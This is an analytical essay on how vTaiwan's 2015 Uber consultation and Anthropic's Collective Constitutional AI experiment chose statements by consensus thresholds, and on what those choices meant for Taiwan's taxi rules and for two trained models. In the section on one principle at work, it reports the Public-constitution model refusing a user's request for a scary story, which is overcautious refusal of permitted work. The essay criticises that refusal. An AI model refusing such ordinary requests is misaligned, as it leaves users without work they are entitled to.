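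| Statement | Agreement | Voters | On Tang's slides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should use Uber's challenge to improve taxis | 95% | 233 | Yes |
| Drivers should be vetted and both sides protected; safety comes first | 94% | 471 | Yes |
| UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance | 92% | 555 | Only within a longer statement |
| Regulations should keep up with technology | 91% | 396 | Yes |
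| The sharing economy reduces waste | 87% | 413 | No |
| Uber can create flexible jobs | 87% | 417 | No |
| Transport rules should be fair and not protect vested interests | 86% | 429 | Yes |
| Ordering a car by app makes deliberate detours less likely | 84% | 415 | No |
| Something like carpooling, but with the driver charging, is workable | 82% | 487 | No |
| Uber offers a chance to ride in luxury cars | 81% | 407 | No |
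| Uber is a sharing platform, not an employer | 78% | 396 | No |
| Uber resolves complaints more efficiently than taxi firms | 75% | 311 | No |

Of the twelve statements, the famous one about improving taxis had the highest agreement but the fewest voters. Only 233 of the more than 1,700 participants voted on it.

Tang's slides contain five more proposals for which Uber gave no figures:

- Uber should find a way to satisfy Taiwanese society about its taxes.
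- UberX cars should display their registration, licence and driver's details.
- Transport, like food and medicine, needs stricter checks than other services.
- Private cars should be registered, limited to two shifts a day and covered by extra passenger insurance.
- Drivers should be free to join several fleets and platforms.

The slides also include a demand to shut down UberX's unlawful activity without asking the public. This statement cannot have met the 80% rule, because it drew more disagreement than any other in the conversation. It was presumably included because most participants rejected it. If so, vTaiwan's selection allowed for shared disagreement, which the group-aware score would have ranked near the bottom.

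Five statements with more than 80% agreement do not appear on the slides, and all five are favourable to Uber or its business model. A statement therefore had to reach 80% agreement to become a recommendation, but reaching it was not enough. In a later conversation, Tang said that vTaiwan wanted to discuss only the taxation, insurance and registration of UberX drivers, which would explain why the organisers left out luxury cars and detours.

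It explains the omission of paid carpooling less well, since that statement was close to the prompt's question of whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxis. The organisers did include the general wish for regulations to keep up with technology, which has no more to do with tax, insurance or registration than paid carpooling does. They evidently made a second selection by judgement, but Tang does not give the criteria. The omissions probably did little harm, because Uber attended the meeting and could raise the missing points itself.

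### The contested statements

The four statements that Tang used to show how the two groups differed, such as the demand to cancel Uber's company registration, did not reach the agenda. In Nishio's translation of Tang's blog post, two of them have more than 80% support. One is about the transport ministry's responsibility for unlicensed vehicles (87%), and the other praises UberX for breaking the unwritten rule about taxi fleets (93%). But Tang presents each as typical of one group, so the percentages are presumably for that group alone. An 80% threshold for vTaiwan is therefore unclear unless it specifies whose agreement is measured.

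In Uber's analysis, people who had used Uber disagreed with those who had not on two further statements. One was that UberX felt safe even without professional licences or marked cars, because the app recorded every trip. 83% of those who had used Uber agreed, compared with 45% of the others. The other was that Uber's existing protection for passengers was sufficient and that it should be allowed to operate. 81% of those who had used Uber agreed, compared with 34% of the others. Neither statement could have reached 80% agreement overall unless more than nine in ten of its voters had used Uber.

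### Whether vTaiwan used 80% elsewhere

The available accounts of other vTaiwan consultations do not mention a percentage. Tang says that the consultation on Airbnb, the home-rental platform, produced "a finer agreement" than the one on Uber, and Barry reports that vTaiwan ended the deadlock over online alcohol sales in three to five months, but neither says how many people had to support a point. The Computational Democracy Project's case page refers only to "rough consensus". Miller's report on the 2019 meeting about electric vehicles, reposted as *We dream of a consensus-based politics* (2019), describes an agenda of issues on which "most people agreed", which could mean anything above 50%.

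Tang called the formula a heuristic for two groups, which also suggests it was a working rule rather than a permanent one. The evidence supports an 80% cut-off only for the Uber meeting.

### How 95 ideas became a cut-off of 0.723

In the American experiment, Huang and colleagues arrived at the cut-off in three steps:

1. They counted the distinct ideas in the Standard constitution. Its 58 principles often contain several ideas and sometimes repeat one, and the total came to 95.
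2. Two people split the public's statements into ideas.
3. The team took statements in order of group-aware consensus, the product of the two groups' estimated agreement rates, until they had 95 different ideas.

This put the effective cut-off at 0.723. A statement that only repeated an earlier idea took none of the 95 places, while one asking the AI to be "kind, honest, and helpful" could take three. The selection therefore depended partly on how many ideas each statement contained.

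Huang and colleagues give two reasons for matching the Standard constitution. First, they had not modified their training algorithms, and felt that these were more likely to work if the new constitution was similar to the old one in length and density of ideas. Second, they wanted to compare two models that differed only in their constitutions, and a much longer or shorter list would have made it harder to tell whether the content or the length had caused a difference. They add that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold.

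These are good reasons for an experiment, but the match was only partial. After the team merged similar statements, the public's 95 ideas filled 75 principles, or about 1.3 ideas per principle, compared with 1.6 in the Standard constitution. The Standard constitution is also repetitive (the word "harmless" appears six times), whereas the researchers removed repetition from the public's version.

Under this rule, the length of Anthropic's constitution also determined the length of the public's. By a rough calculation, if Anthropic's had contained about 20 more ideas, the cut-off would have fallen to about 0.70 and about 25 more statements would have qualified, with no change in the public's opinions.

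Choosing a fixed number of ideas doesn't guarantee consensus, either. If the participants had been deeply divided, the researchers would still have chosen 95 ideas, but from lower-scoring statements. In this case, all 95 ideas had at least 72% estimated support in both groups. Under the Taiwanese rule, by contrast, a divided public might have left the meeting with nothing on its agenda.

Huang and colleagues do not say whether they settled on the rule before or after they saw the scores.

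### The alternatives

Huang and colleagues mention several other ways they could have chosen the statements, including using a different threshold. The median score was 0.70, so a cut-off there would have admitted half of the 275 statements instead of about 41%.

Another option was to match the number of principles instead of the number of ideas. This would have raised the cut-off and reduced the public's constitution from 75 principles to 58. Either count is a reasonable measure of length, and the paper gives no reason to think that the model would have trained badly on 58 principles.

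The researchers could also have kept every statement and used the scores as weights, so that training drew on popular principles more often. This would have avoided a sharp line between 0.72 and 0.73. But if the weights were simply the scores, training would have used the excluded statements between 38% and 54% of the time. The mean score was 0.64, so the scores of all 275 statements add up to about 176. The roughly 113 selected statements, which scored between 0.723 and 0.96, account for between 82 and 108 of that. To reduce the excluded statements' share, the researchers would have had to make the weights fall off more steeply, and the steepness would have been another arbitrary choice.

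### How close the line was

The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. The mean was lower than the median because a minority of statements scored very low, while many clustered around the middle and upper part of the range. The cut-off fell within this cluster, just above the median.

Differences this small are well within sampling error. The participants cast 38,252 votes, which is at most 139 per accepted statement on average. Assuming two groups of equal size, that is about 70 votes per group. If 85% of each group agrees with a statement, each group's estimate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of

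√(0.85 × 0.15 / 70) ≈ 0.043

Multiplying the two estimates gives a score of about 0.72 with a standard error of

√2 × 0.85 × 0.043 ≈ 0.05

The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 0.10, so only statements scoring above roughly 0.8 or below roughly 0.6 were clearly on one side of the cut-off. A different random selection of voters could have put a statement with a score in between on the other side. The 25 or so statements between the median and the cut-off were all within half a standard error of qualifying.

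The calculation is approximate, because the groups may have differed in size and the statements in number of votes. If one group had four times as many members as the other, the standard error would rise to about 0.06. For a statement submitted late that collected only 40 votes, it would be about 0.10. Statements with more votes than average would have smaller errors, and the routing formula tends to give popular statements more votes.

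Very few votes were enough to pass. Because of the imaginary votes in the formula, a statement that everyone agreed with needed five votes in each group:

- With four agree votes in each group, the score is (5/6)² = 0.69.
- With five, it is (6/7)² = 0.73.

If one person in each group disagreed or passed, the statement needed 12 votes per group to reach the cut-off. Huang and colleagues do not mention a minimum number of votes, so in theory ten people could have put a principle into the constitution.

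In a short second round of voting, each of the 1,002 participants could have voted on ten of the 50 statements nearest the cut-off. Each of those statements would have received about 200 more votes, reducing the standard error from about 0.05 to 0.03. Many statements would still have been too close to the cut-off to classify with confidence, but the researchers could have reported which ones were clearly above or below it.

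### What failed

Huang and colleagues list four examples of statements that failed because of low overall agreement:

- The AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.
- The AI should not give advice.
- The AI should be an ordained minister.
- The AI should have emotion.

These statements were probably far from the cut-off, and almost any sensible rule would have rejected the one about the ordained minister. Statements that narrowly missed the cut-off would be more informative, but the paper does not list them.

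Two opposing statements about the common good and individual liberty missed the cut-off because the groups did not reach consensus on them. They are the experiment's main example of a public disagreement, but the researchers had written both as seed statements and tagged them as potentially controversial.

Milder versions of both ideas passed. One principle in the Public constitution favours the response that "most encourages the common good between humans", and another favours the response that "most respects human autonomy". Unlike the failed statements, these principles don't specify which value should take priority when the two conflict, so people who disagree about that can easily support both.

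A developer, however, needs to know which principles take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included each principle independently and left the trade-offs to the model. Some of this was unavoidable, because the public did not agree on the question about liberty and the common good. But the constitution contains two agreeable principles and no record that participants considered the question and disagreed.

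Anthropic thought some of the other seed statements missing from the constitution were important. One was that the AI should not act as if it were giving professional advice, such as medical or legal advice. The Standard constitution has separate principles on medical, legal and financial advice, and the Public constitution has none. Participants may have wanted medical help from a chatbot, or the statement may have narrowly missed the cut-off. The published votes would show which. Seed statements that the AI should obey the user and that it should address historical injustices are also missing.

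### What passed

Most of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* are clear enough to help a model choose between two answers. Examples are to avoid invading privacy, to ask for clarification when a question is unclear, and to be accessible to people with disabilities. But the list also tells the model to choose the response that:

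- "has the most good qualities"
- "is least scary"
- "is more convenient"
- "is most worthwhile"
- "is most acceptable"

These statements probably scored well because hardly anyone wants an AI to be scary or inconvenient. Some give a model almost no guidance. An instruction to choose the most acceptable response doesn't specify what is acceptable or to whom, so the model has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. "Least scary" is more specific, but it is a poor rule when a user asks for a ghost story.

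Each new idea took one of the 95 places, so a vague principle such as "more convenient" may also have displaced a more useful one just below the cut-off. The researchers could have excluded statements that were too vague to apply, as they had excluded others that a constitution could not achieve. That would have improved the constitution but increased their influence over it, which they were trying to limit.

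Some principles that passed are hard to reconcile. Under one, the model should choose the response most likely to "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter". Under another, it should not choose responses that give advice on unlawful acts. The two would conflict if a user asked how to pick a lock to burgle a house. The cut-off did not prevent this because it was applied to each statement separately.

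### What the low polarisation means

The polarisation index that Huang and colleagues used to measure division is

PI = 1 − |agree votes − disagree votes| / all votes

Passes are included in the total number of votes, so they can raise the index even when nobody disagrees. If 60% of voters agree and 40% pass, the index is 0.40, the same as if 80% agree and 20% disagree. If everyone passes, it is 1. The researchers therefore also calculated an adjusted index by multiplying the original by the share of voters who did not pass. The adjusted index is 0.24 when 60% agree and 40% pass, and remains 0.40 when 80% agree and 20% disagree.

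The median was 0.25 for the plain index and 0.23 for the adjusted one. Together, these suggest that a typical statement had about 84% agreement, 8% disagreement and 8% passes. This fits the median group-aware score, since 0.84 squared is about 0.70.

Huang and colleagues conclude from these figures that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave, and suggest that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides". The conclusion is right about the statements people voted on, but the suggestion goes further than the data. The researchers report nothing about participants' political parties and, for privacy reasons, did not break down the votes by demographic group, so readers can't tell from the paper whether Democrats and Republicans agreed.

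The index can also miss a division between groups. If 85% of participants form one group and all agree with a statement, while the other 15% form another and all disagree, the index is 0.30, barely above the median, even though the two groups are completely opposed.

The polarisation index covers all 275 accepted statements, including those that failed the cut-off, so the cut-off did not cause the low polarisation. Moderation and routing, which came earlier, may have contributed. Moderators removed hateful and offensive statements, some of which would probably have divided people. But they also removed duplicates, and if these were mostly popular ideas, keeping them would have made the median index even lower, so moderation could have raised or lowered the index overall. Routing showed participants many agreeable statements, which may have encouraged them to write agreeable statements too.

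The prompt probably mattered more. According to Anthropic, it read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", which invites general rules of good conduct. Most people support honesty and oppose cruelty, whatever their politics. But two people who both want an "unbiased" chatbot might disagree about whether a given answer on abortion was biased. Huang and colleagues recognise that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it, and suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases.

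The median is taken over statements, so it also depends on what people chose to write about. Fifty more statements in favour of politeness would have lowered the median even if no one's opinions had changed. Gelauff's comparison of 119 Polis conversations showed that broad agreement with participants' statements is common.

The eight seeds tagged as controversial are the best available evidence of how participants responded to harder questions. None clearly became a principle, so participants do not seem to have agreed about everything to do with AI. Most statements they voted on gave them little to disagree about. A researcher could check this with the published votes by comparing the polarisation index of those eight seeds with that of the other 267 statements.

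## From selected statements to regulations and training principles

After organisers select the statements, someone has to turn them into regulations that a ministry can enforce or principles that a developer can use to train a model. In Taiwan, the companies, taxi drivers and ministries discussed the statements in public before the cabinet decided what to do. In Collective Constitutional AI, a few researchers merged the statements and rewrote them as instructions for a model.

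### The meeting on Uber

Audrey Tang opened the meeting of August 27, 2015 with six joint recommendations from the Polis conversation. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), Tang warned that some of them contradicted each other. The transport ministry, Uber and the taxi operator Taiwan Taxi then responded.

Participants had agreed that regulations should keep up with technology, but Uber and the ministry drew opposite conclusions from this. Uber took it as support for a new law that would let people share their private cars for money. The ministry's official replied that Taiwan already had the kind of taxi law other countries were moving towards. The official also responded to the demand that rules should not protect vested interests, arguing that taxis were not a vested interest because anyone could still join the trade. Taiwan Taxi said it would do better than Uber if it could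 also vary its prices.

Discussion at the meeting also added details that the votes could not provide. Nearly everyone had agreed that UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance, and Uber said it provided NT$20 million of extra protection. When a participant asked which insurer covered this and whether he could see the policy, Uber's representatives could not answer. Uber later promised to send the policy to the office of Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge. The statement that Uber was a platform and not an employer also had broad support, but one speaker objected that this was a question for the law, not for public opinion.

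Shareable reports Tang's summary of each side's commitments. Uber would encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and would review its insurance with the transport minister. The taxi drivers' association was willing to work with Uber's taxi-booking service on agreed terms, and Taiwan Taxi promised better service in exchange for prices that varied with demand. Uber's commitments are less definite in the transcript. Its lawyer indicated that licences were a smaller obstacle than the requirement to buy new vehicles, and said it would be a pity if Taiwan only wanted another taxi company. The chair said the process was still at "stage zero", the collection of opinions, with at least 30 more days of online discussion to come.

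### The rules that followed

In December 2015 the transport ministry sent the cabinet a draft policy that divided taxis into ordinary yellow taxis and reserved taxis, which could be any colour. Taipei Times (2016) reported that the ministry had prepared the draft after studying similar laws in Malaysia and Singapore, so vTaiwan was not the only influence.

The government ratified the points of consensus in May 2016, and Collins and Tang (2016) discussed two of them in an interview that July. The first was that private cars dispatched through a digital platform should be legal and need not be yellow, although only yellow taxis could pick people up off the street. The second was that the government should support similar platforms run by cooperatives in areas with poor transport. This point does not match any of the shared statements on Tang's slides or in Uber's analysis. At the meeting, however,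 one speaker had suggested trying Uber in remote and Indigenous townships that had no taxis nearby, and a professor of transport had supported starting there. The second point therefore seems to have come from the discussion rather than from the statements Polis selected.

Tang also described three measures that were not part of the consensus. The new administration wanted to cancel Uber's permission to invest in Taiwan, sue it for tax fraud and keep fining UberX drivers.

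The new category of taxi became law later that year. The transport regulations in force from October 25, 2016, *汽車運輸業管理規則* (2016), allow taxi companies to run "multi-purpose" taxis, which passengers book in advance through an internet platform. Under Article 91, reproduced in *汽車運輸業管理規則第九十一條修正條文對照表*, these taxis must have a meter and cannot be yellow. Their drivers need a professional licence and a taxi driver's registration.

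At the same time, the government made Uber's existing service much riskier to run by raising the maximum fine for unlicensed operators from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, then about US$780,000. Taipei Times (2016) reported in December that lawmakers from all parties supported the increase. The *調查報告* on multi-purpose taxis by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, dates the change to January 4, 2017. Uber stopped its service in February. It returned on April 13 with cars and drivers from rental companies, according to the Control Yuan's *調查報告* on the sharing economy.

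The ministry closed that route in 2019. In April, Taipei Times (2019) quoted the ministry's position that Uber should join the multi-purpose taxi programme if it wanted to keep operating as it did. A new article of the regulations, added on June 6, separated app-based car rental from taxis and gave existing services four months to comply. *汽車運輸業管理規則第一百零三條之一修正總說明* explains that the ministry later allowed more time because not all rental drivers could take the taxi examination within four months. After several months of talks, Uber announced that it would work with multi-purpose taxi fleets.

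### Which points survived

The table compares the main points of agreement with what happened to them.

| What participants supported | What happened |
|---|---|
| Taxis should improve in response to Uber | Taxi companies gained a new service that passengers book by app |
| Drivers should be vetted, and safety comes first | Drivers need a professional licence and a taxi registration |
| UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance | Uber's cars became taxis, which must carry it according to Taiwan Taxi |
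| Uber should satisfy society about its taxes | Uber registered as a Taiwanese company, according to Tang |
| Private cars should be registered, insured and limited to two shifts a day | The government raised the fines for private cars and required Uber's drivers to join the taxi system |
| Paid carpooling is workable (82% agreed, but the organisers left it off Tang's slides) | The government did not legalise it in the form Uber wanted |

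Most of the demands about safety, insurance and tax made it into the regulations, but UberX did not continue in its original form, in which people without a taxi licence drove passengers in their own cars. The prompt was whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxis, and the government eventually answered that it largely did. The selected statements had not settled this, because someone who wanted to legalise UberX and someone who wanted to ban it could both support fair rules, insured cars and better taxis.

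Moats and Tseng write that the consensus entered the legislative process and led the ministry to revise several clauses. This is plausible, since the first ratified point closely resembles the multi-purpose taxi. But the ministry's draft also drew on foreign laws, and ministers would probably have had to regulate Uber anyway. Nobody can tell from the sequence of events alone which clauses would have been different without the vote.

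It is particularly unclear how surge pricing (charging more when demand is high) entered the agreement. In a talk published by SayIt (2025), Tang says that Polis produced nine points of consensus, including that Uber could raise prices at peak times but not undercut the taxi meter at other times. Tang's 2015 slides do contain nine shared statements, not counting the widely rejected demand to shut UberX down, but none of them is about surge pricing. The idea may have entered the agreement through Taiwan Taxi's request at the meeting.

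In another conversation on archive.tw, Tang says the rules for app-booked taxis include a surge-pricing clause that came from the 2015 consultation. Uber's *A Failure In Due Process*, written during the 2019 dispute, claims that those rules did not allow "dynamic and upfront pricing". Perhaps the rules allowed some higher fares but not prices that an app recalculated for each trip. When Uber agreed to join the scheme, it welcomed the minister's plans for app-based meters and upfront prices, which suggests the ministry had by then offered more flexibility.

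### How often vTaiwan led to government action

The figure usually cited for vTaiwan's success is that 80% of its consultations led to decisive government action. Democracy Technologies traces it to vTaiwan's own website, where the total was 26 issues between 2015 and 2018, which would mean about 21 led to action. vTaiwan used the same percentage in 2023 for more than 28 cases, so it may be a rounded figure that nobody recalculated. To check it, an outside researcher would need a list of the cases and the government's action in each.

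Yang and Bachmann write that vTaiwan contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. They seem to have confused issues with laws, because the website gave 26 as the total number of issues and did not state that all of them had led to action.

Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret. At the Uber meeting, the chair explained that vTaiwan took only issues where most of the people affected were online. Ministries may also have been more willing to bring issues on which they already planned to act. An 80% success rate on such issues would not mean that vTaiwan could change a reluctant government's mind.

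Tang described the Uber process in 2016 as one in which cabinet members made the decisions, "informed by" the survey, the Polis results and the meeting. Paula Berman goes further in an essay that Nishio excerpts, calling the use of Polis binding because the government promised to adopt each point or explain why not. A duty to explain is useful, but a government can fulfil it and still reject everything. One policymaker quoted by Democracy Technologies called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth".

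Yang and Bachmann's field study does not establish how much influence vTaiwan now has. In December 2024, 104 people voted online about AI regulation and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei, with some doing both. The organisers intended the results as input for Taiwan's planned basic law on AI. Yang and Bachmann measured how many workshop participants changed their opinions and how far the group moved towards agreement. Neither measure shows whether officials used the results.

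The government has meanwhile put more of its resources into Join, its own online participation platform. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describes Join as strongly institutionalised, with officials who support petitioners and responses that tend to be thorough. By June 2022, 289 of the 13,853 proposals made on Join, or about 2%, had reached the threshold of 5,000 supporters. The foundation considers vTaiwan, which uses Polis to find agreement between opinion groups, better at deliberation, but vTaiwan has a weaker link to government.

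### Merging the American statements

In the American experiment, the selected statements went straight to the researchers. Three people independently decided which statements repeated the same idea and how to combine them, then settled their differences by discussion. Huang and colleagues published the result as a table, so readers can follow most of the mergers.

The largest merger on impartiality began with ten statements and ended with four principles. The table paraphrases the statements.

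| Participants' statements | Final principle: choose the response that... |
|---|---|
| Have no bias; be unbiased; be objective and unbiased on any topic; stay objective on any issue* | is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic" |
| Give all sides of a question or political disagreement; always present every side; reflect both sides of the political spectrum | gives balanced, objective information on all sides of a situation |
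| Show concern for all, but stick with facts and leave out opinions; stay unbiased and state only proven facts | "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion" |
| Encourage users to look at other sources*; perhaps warn them to do outside research | most encourages users to look elsewhere or not rely only on the model |

The two entries with an asterisk come from one statement, which the researchers split between two principles.

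The mergers kept the main ideas but lost some details. None of the four principles includes one participant's wish for an AI to show concern for everyone. Two people mentioned politics, but the final wording refers only to "a situation". Another asked for proven facts only, which is stricter than a preference for facts over opinion.

Merging also produced sentences that nobody had voted on. Suppose three statements each have 85% support in both of two groups. If nobody rejects more than one statement, only 55% of each group supports all three, and a combined statement might score about 0.30, far below the cut-off. This is the worst case, and people who like one statement about fairness probably like the next. But merged principles, such as the one on the common good, peaceful dialogue and flourishing communities, which combines three statements, have no measured level of support. The researchers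 could have asked the participants to vote on the merged versions.

The published table also contains an error. The row for the principle on accepting all types of people lists two statements about asking users for clarification, apparently copied from the next row, so readers cannot see which statements produced that principle.

### Why repeated ideas got no extra weight

Huang and colleagues merged repeated ideas so that an idea would not have more influence on training just because several people had submitted it. If training used every principle equally often, the four principles on objectivity would account for about 5% of the uses. Without merging, objectivity would have accounted for about 9%, or ten of roughly 113 selected statements.

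The researchers' choice was reasonable because the number of repeats left at the end depended partly on moderation. Moderators had already rejected many duplicates, and participants had not seen all the earlier statements when they wrote their own. Repetition might still have been a rough measure of how strongly people felt, which Polis votes do not record, since people may write most often about what matters most to them.

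The Standard constitution, however, kept its repetitions. It also has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds. Its last 15 principles, about a quarter of the total, concern an AI's ambitions, its sense of self or the danger it poses to humanity. By a rough count, only four of the 75 public principles are mainly about these topics. The experiment therefore compared lists that differed in emphasis as well as content.

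The merging also left some repetition in the Public constitution. Thirteen statements on reliability and honesty became eight principles, including separate ones for responses that are close to the truth, responses that are truthful and honest, and responses that are "as truthful as possible". Honesty therefore got twice as many principles as objectivity, although it had only three more statements.

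### Turning wishes into comparisons

The researchers then rewrote the statements as principles for Constitutional AI training. Participants had written that an AI should or should not do something, a format the researchers chose because they found it clearer for participants. The training compares pairs of responses, so the researchers reworded nearly every statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that...". They tried to change as little else as possible.

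Rewording the statements as instructions for choosing between responses changes their meaning slightly. "The AI should never be harmful to anyone" is a prohibition, while an instruction to choose the least harmful response can be followed even when both responses are harmful. Most of the principles only rank one response above another, but two, on self-harm and unlawful acts, also ban choosing certain responses.

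The form also limits each principle to judging the text of a response. Participants asked for an AI that was accessible to people with disabilities, and some may have meant the product itself, for example that it should work with a screen reader. Training on the resulting principle can reward considerate answers but cannot change the product's design.

### How the constitutions differ

The researchers estimated the overlap at about 50% by labelling each principle with one or two words, such as "objectivity", and looking for labels that appeared in both constitutions. The figure is rough because it depends on how broad the labels are. For example, they matched the public's principle on sexual harassment to a Standard principle against insulting or harassing responses, but considered the match borderline.

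Anthropic lists the main differences. The Public constitution puts more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on accessibility, including clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities. It more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid. The public also wanted creative responses, which the Standard constitution does not mention. The Standard constitution includes a principle favoring responses suitable for children, which has no close match in the Public constitution.

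One of the public's principles closely follows Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human or letting a human come to harm.

### How the two models performed

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution in 2023. Both had the same size and design as Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic has long since replaced. The results show how changing the constitution affected those two models, but they are weak evidence about current models.

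The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question about people doesn't include enough information to answer it. The Public model had lower bias scores than the Standard model in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain this.

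That is possible, but the principles on objectivity could have had the same effect by making the model more reluctant to guess. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution. Training several with different random seeds would have shown how much the scores vary by chance.

The other scores were close:

| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
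| MMLU (knowledge and language) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| "Harmfulness" (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Elo ratings turn the results of many pairwise comparisons into scores on a single scale. Here, people talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant.

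The paper labels the last row "harmfulness" in the table, which would make the Standard model worse, but "harmlessness" in the text, which would make it better. The paper then concludes that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. "Harmlessness" is the most likely meaning, because it is one of the two qualities the researchers say they asked people to judge. In that case the Standard model did slightly better, by a margin just large enough to be statistically significant. The gap was small in practice, since a lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53% of comparisons. In a December 2023 policy memo, Anthropic reported that people found the models equally helpful and harmless.

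Another test compared the models' answers with American opinion surveys. The Public model was not noticeably more conservative or more liberal than the Standard model, but its answers were about two to three percentage points less representative of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion, probably as a result of the public's principles on impartiality.

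### One statement at work

The principle "Choose the response that is least scary" is the simplest example of a selected statement affecting a model. The researchers asked both models for a very scary story about death. The Standard model began one about a girl alone at home who hears a strange noise downstairs. The Public model responded with an apology and a statement that it was not comfortable providing scary stories with graphic depictions of death or violence.

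Hardly anyone who agreed that an AI should not be scary can have meant that it should refuse to tell a scary story when asked. They voted on a general statement, and the training applied it to a case they had not considered. Other principles, such as the one on promoting good mental health, may have contributed to the refusal. The constitution also includes a preference for helpful and creative responses, which would have favoured telling the story.

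The example is suggestive but was not chosen at random. Two of the researchers read the constitutions and wrote prompts they expected to produce different answers. Some other results are more favourable to the Public model. Its answer about the moon landings, for instance, was that they were real, while the Standard model's answer was that it had no view on such a controversial claim.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. Asking a model about its principles is a poor substitute. When they asked the Public model whether it agreed with giving information only when highly confident, its answer described accuracy as a priority but also included an argument against the principle, that withholding information because of lower confidence could limit transparency. Huang and colleagues nevertheless count this answer as agreement.

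A better test would collect questions to which each of the 75 principles applies and have people judge which model's answers fit that principle better. Training may also have made little use of some principles. The researchers gave both models the same set of harmful prompts, and a principle about creativity or clear answers is little help in choosing between two replies to a harmful request. They acknowledge that prompts matched to the Public constitution might have worked better.

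### What Anthropic did afterwards

The December 2023 memo describes the work as an experiment and does not commit Anthropic to using the public's principles in Claude, its commercial model. In the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, however, Anthropic reported adding one principle, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution and credited Collective Constitutional AI as the source. The public's list had gone beyond Anthropic's own in this area, among others.

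In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document in which the company explains its reasoning instead of listing short principles to choose between. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. It is unclear whether the 2023 votes influenced the text.

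## What other selection rules would choose from the same votes

vTaiwan and Collective Constitutional AI both looked for statements that people on every side could accept. An organiser could instead use the votes to find out what most people want, or to give each large body of opinion something of its own. Each aim needs its own rule, and the rules can pick quite different statements from one vote table.

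### Five places for eight statements

In an invented conversation about rules for a chatbot, 100 people all vote on eight statements, and the software divides them into a group of 60 and a group of 40. The organiser wants to select five of the statements.

| The AI should... | Agree in the group of 60 | Agree in the group of 40 | Total agreement | Lowest agreement in a group | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
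| be honest | 57 | 38 | 95% | 95% | 0.87 |
| say when it is unsure | 54 | 36 | 90% | 90% | 0.78 |
| add warnings to medical advice | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 0.023 |
| refuse to write violent stories | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 0.023 |
| keep its political opinions to itself | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 0.023 |
| give medical advice without warnings | 0 | 40 | 40% | 0% | 0.016 |
| write violent stories on request | 0 | 40 | 40% | 0% | 0.016 |
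| share its political opinions when asked | 0 | 40 | 40% | 0% | 0.016 |

Ranking by total agreement selects the two popular statements and then all three that only the majority likes. It selects none that only the minority likes, although the minority makes up two fifths of the participants. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can happen even with a split of 51% to 49%. Polis tries to compensate by also listing the statements typical of each group, but the paper notes that this doesn't guarantee a representative summary.

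The lowest-agreement rule selects the statements on honesty and uncertainty but can't choose among the other six, because they all score zero. GAC selects the same two. It ranks the majority's statements above the minority's only because the imaginary votes in its formula weaken a smaller group's veto slightly more than a larger group's. With the American cut-off of 0.723, the list would stop at two statements. If the organiser required five, GAC would produce the same list as total agreement.

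The two consensus rules can also rank statements differently, because only GAC lets strong support in one group make up for weaker support in another.

### How a proportional rule fills the places

Halpern and colleagues observe that choosing statements by agreement is mathematically the same as electing a committee when voters can approve as many candidates as they like. Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, has developed several proportional methods for such elections. One of them, proportional approval voting, scores whole lists instead of single statements. Each participant contributes 1 point for the first statement on the list that they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The list with the most points wins. Because these points shrink, adding another statement for a bloc that already has several on the list eventually earns less than adding one for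 a bloc that has fewer.

If nobody in the example rejected both popular statements, the honesty statement is chosen first and adds 95 points, and the uncertainty statement is chosen second and adds 47.5. The table shows how many points the next statement from each side would add.

| Place | A majority statement adds | A minority statement adds | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.5 | 14.3 | Majority |
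| 4 | 15.8 | 14.3 | Majority |
| 5 | 12.5 | 14.3 | Minority |

The final list has the two popular statements, two from the majority, and one from the minority. Filling the places one at a time happens to find the best list here, but it may not in larger problems. Finding the best list in those cases can take far too long, so software usually starts with an initial list and keeps swapping statements while the score improves.

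The minority gets only one of the three contested places because the two popular statements also count as representing its members. If the organiser set those two aside and filled all five places from the other six statements, the majority would get three and the minority two, in exact proportion to their sizes.

### Which rule suits a single AI model

Under a consensus rule, a group's disagreement can keep a statement off the list. Proportional approval voting doesn't count disagreement, so the 60 people who reject medical advice without warnings cannot block it. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call the assumption behind Polis the "bridging hypothesis". It holds that a statement represents the public if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. They want designers to state such assumptions openly so that others can contest them, and they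 think the results should inform decisions without binding anyone.

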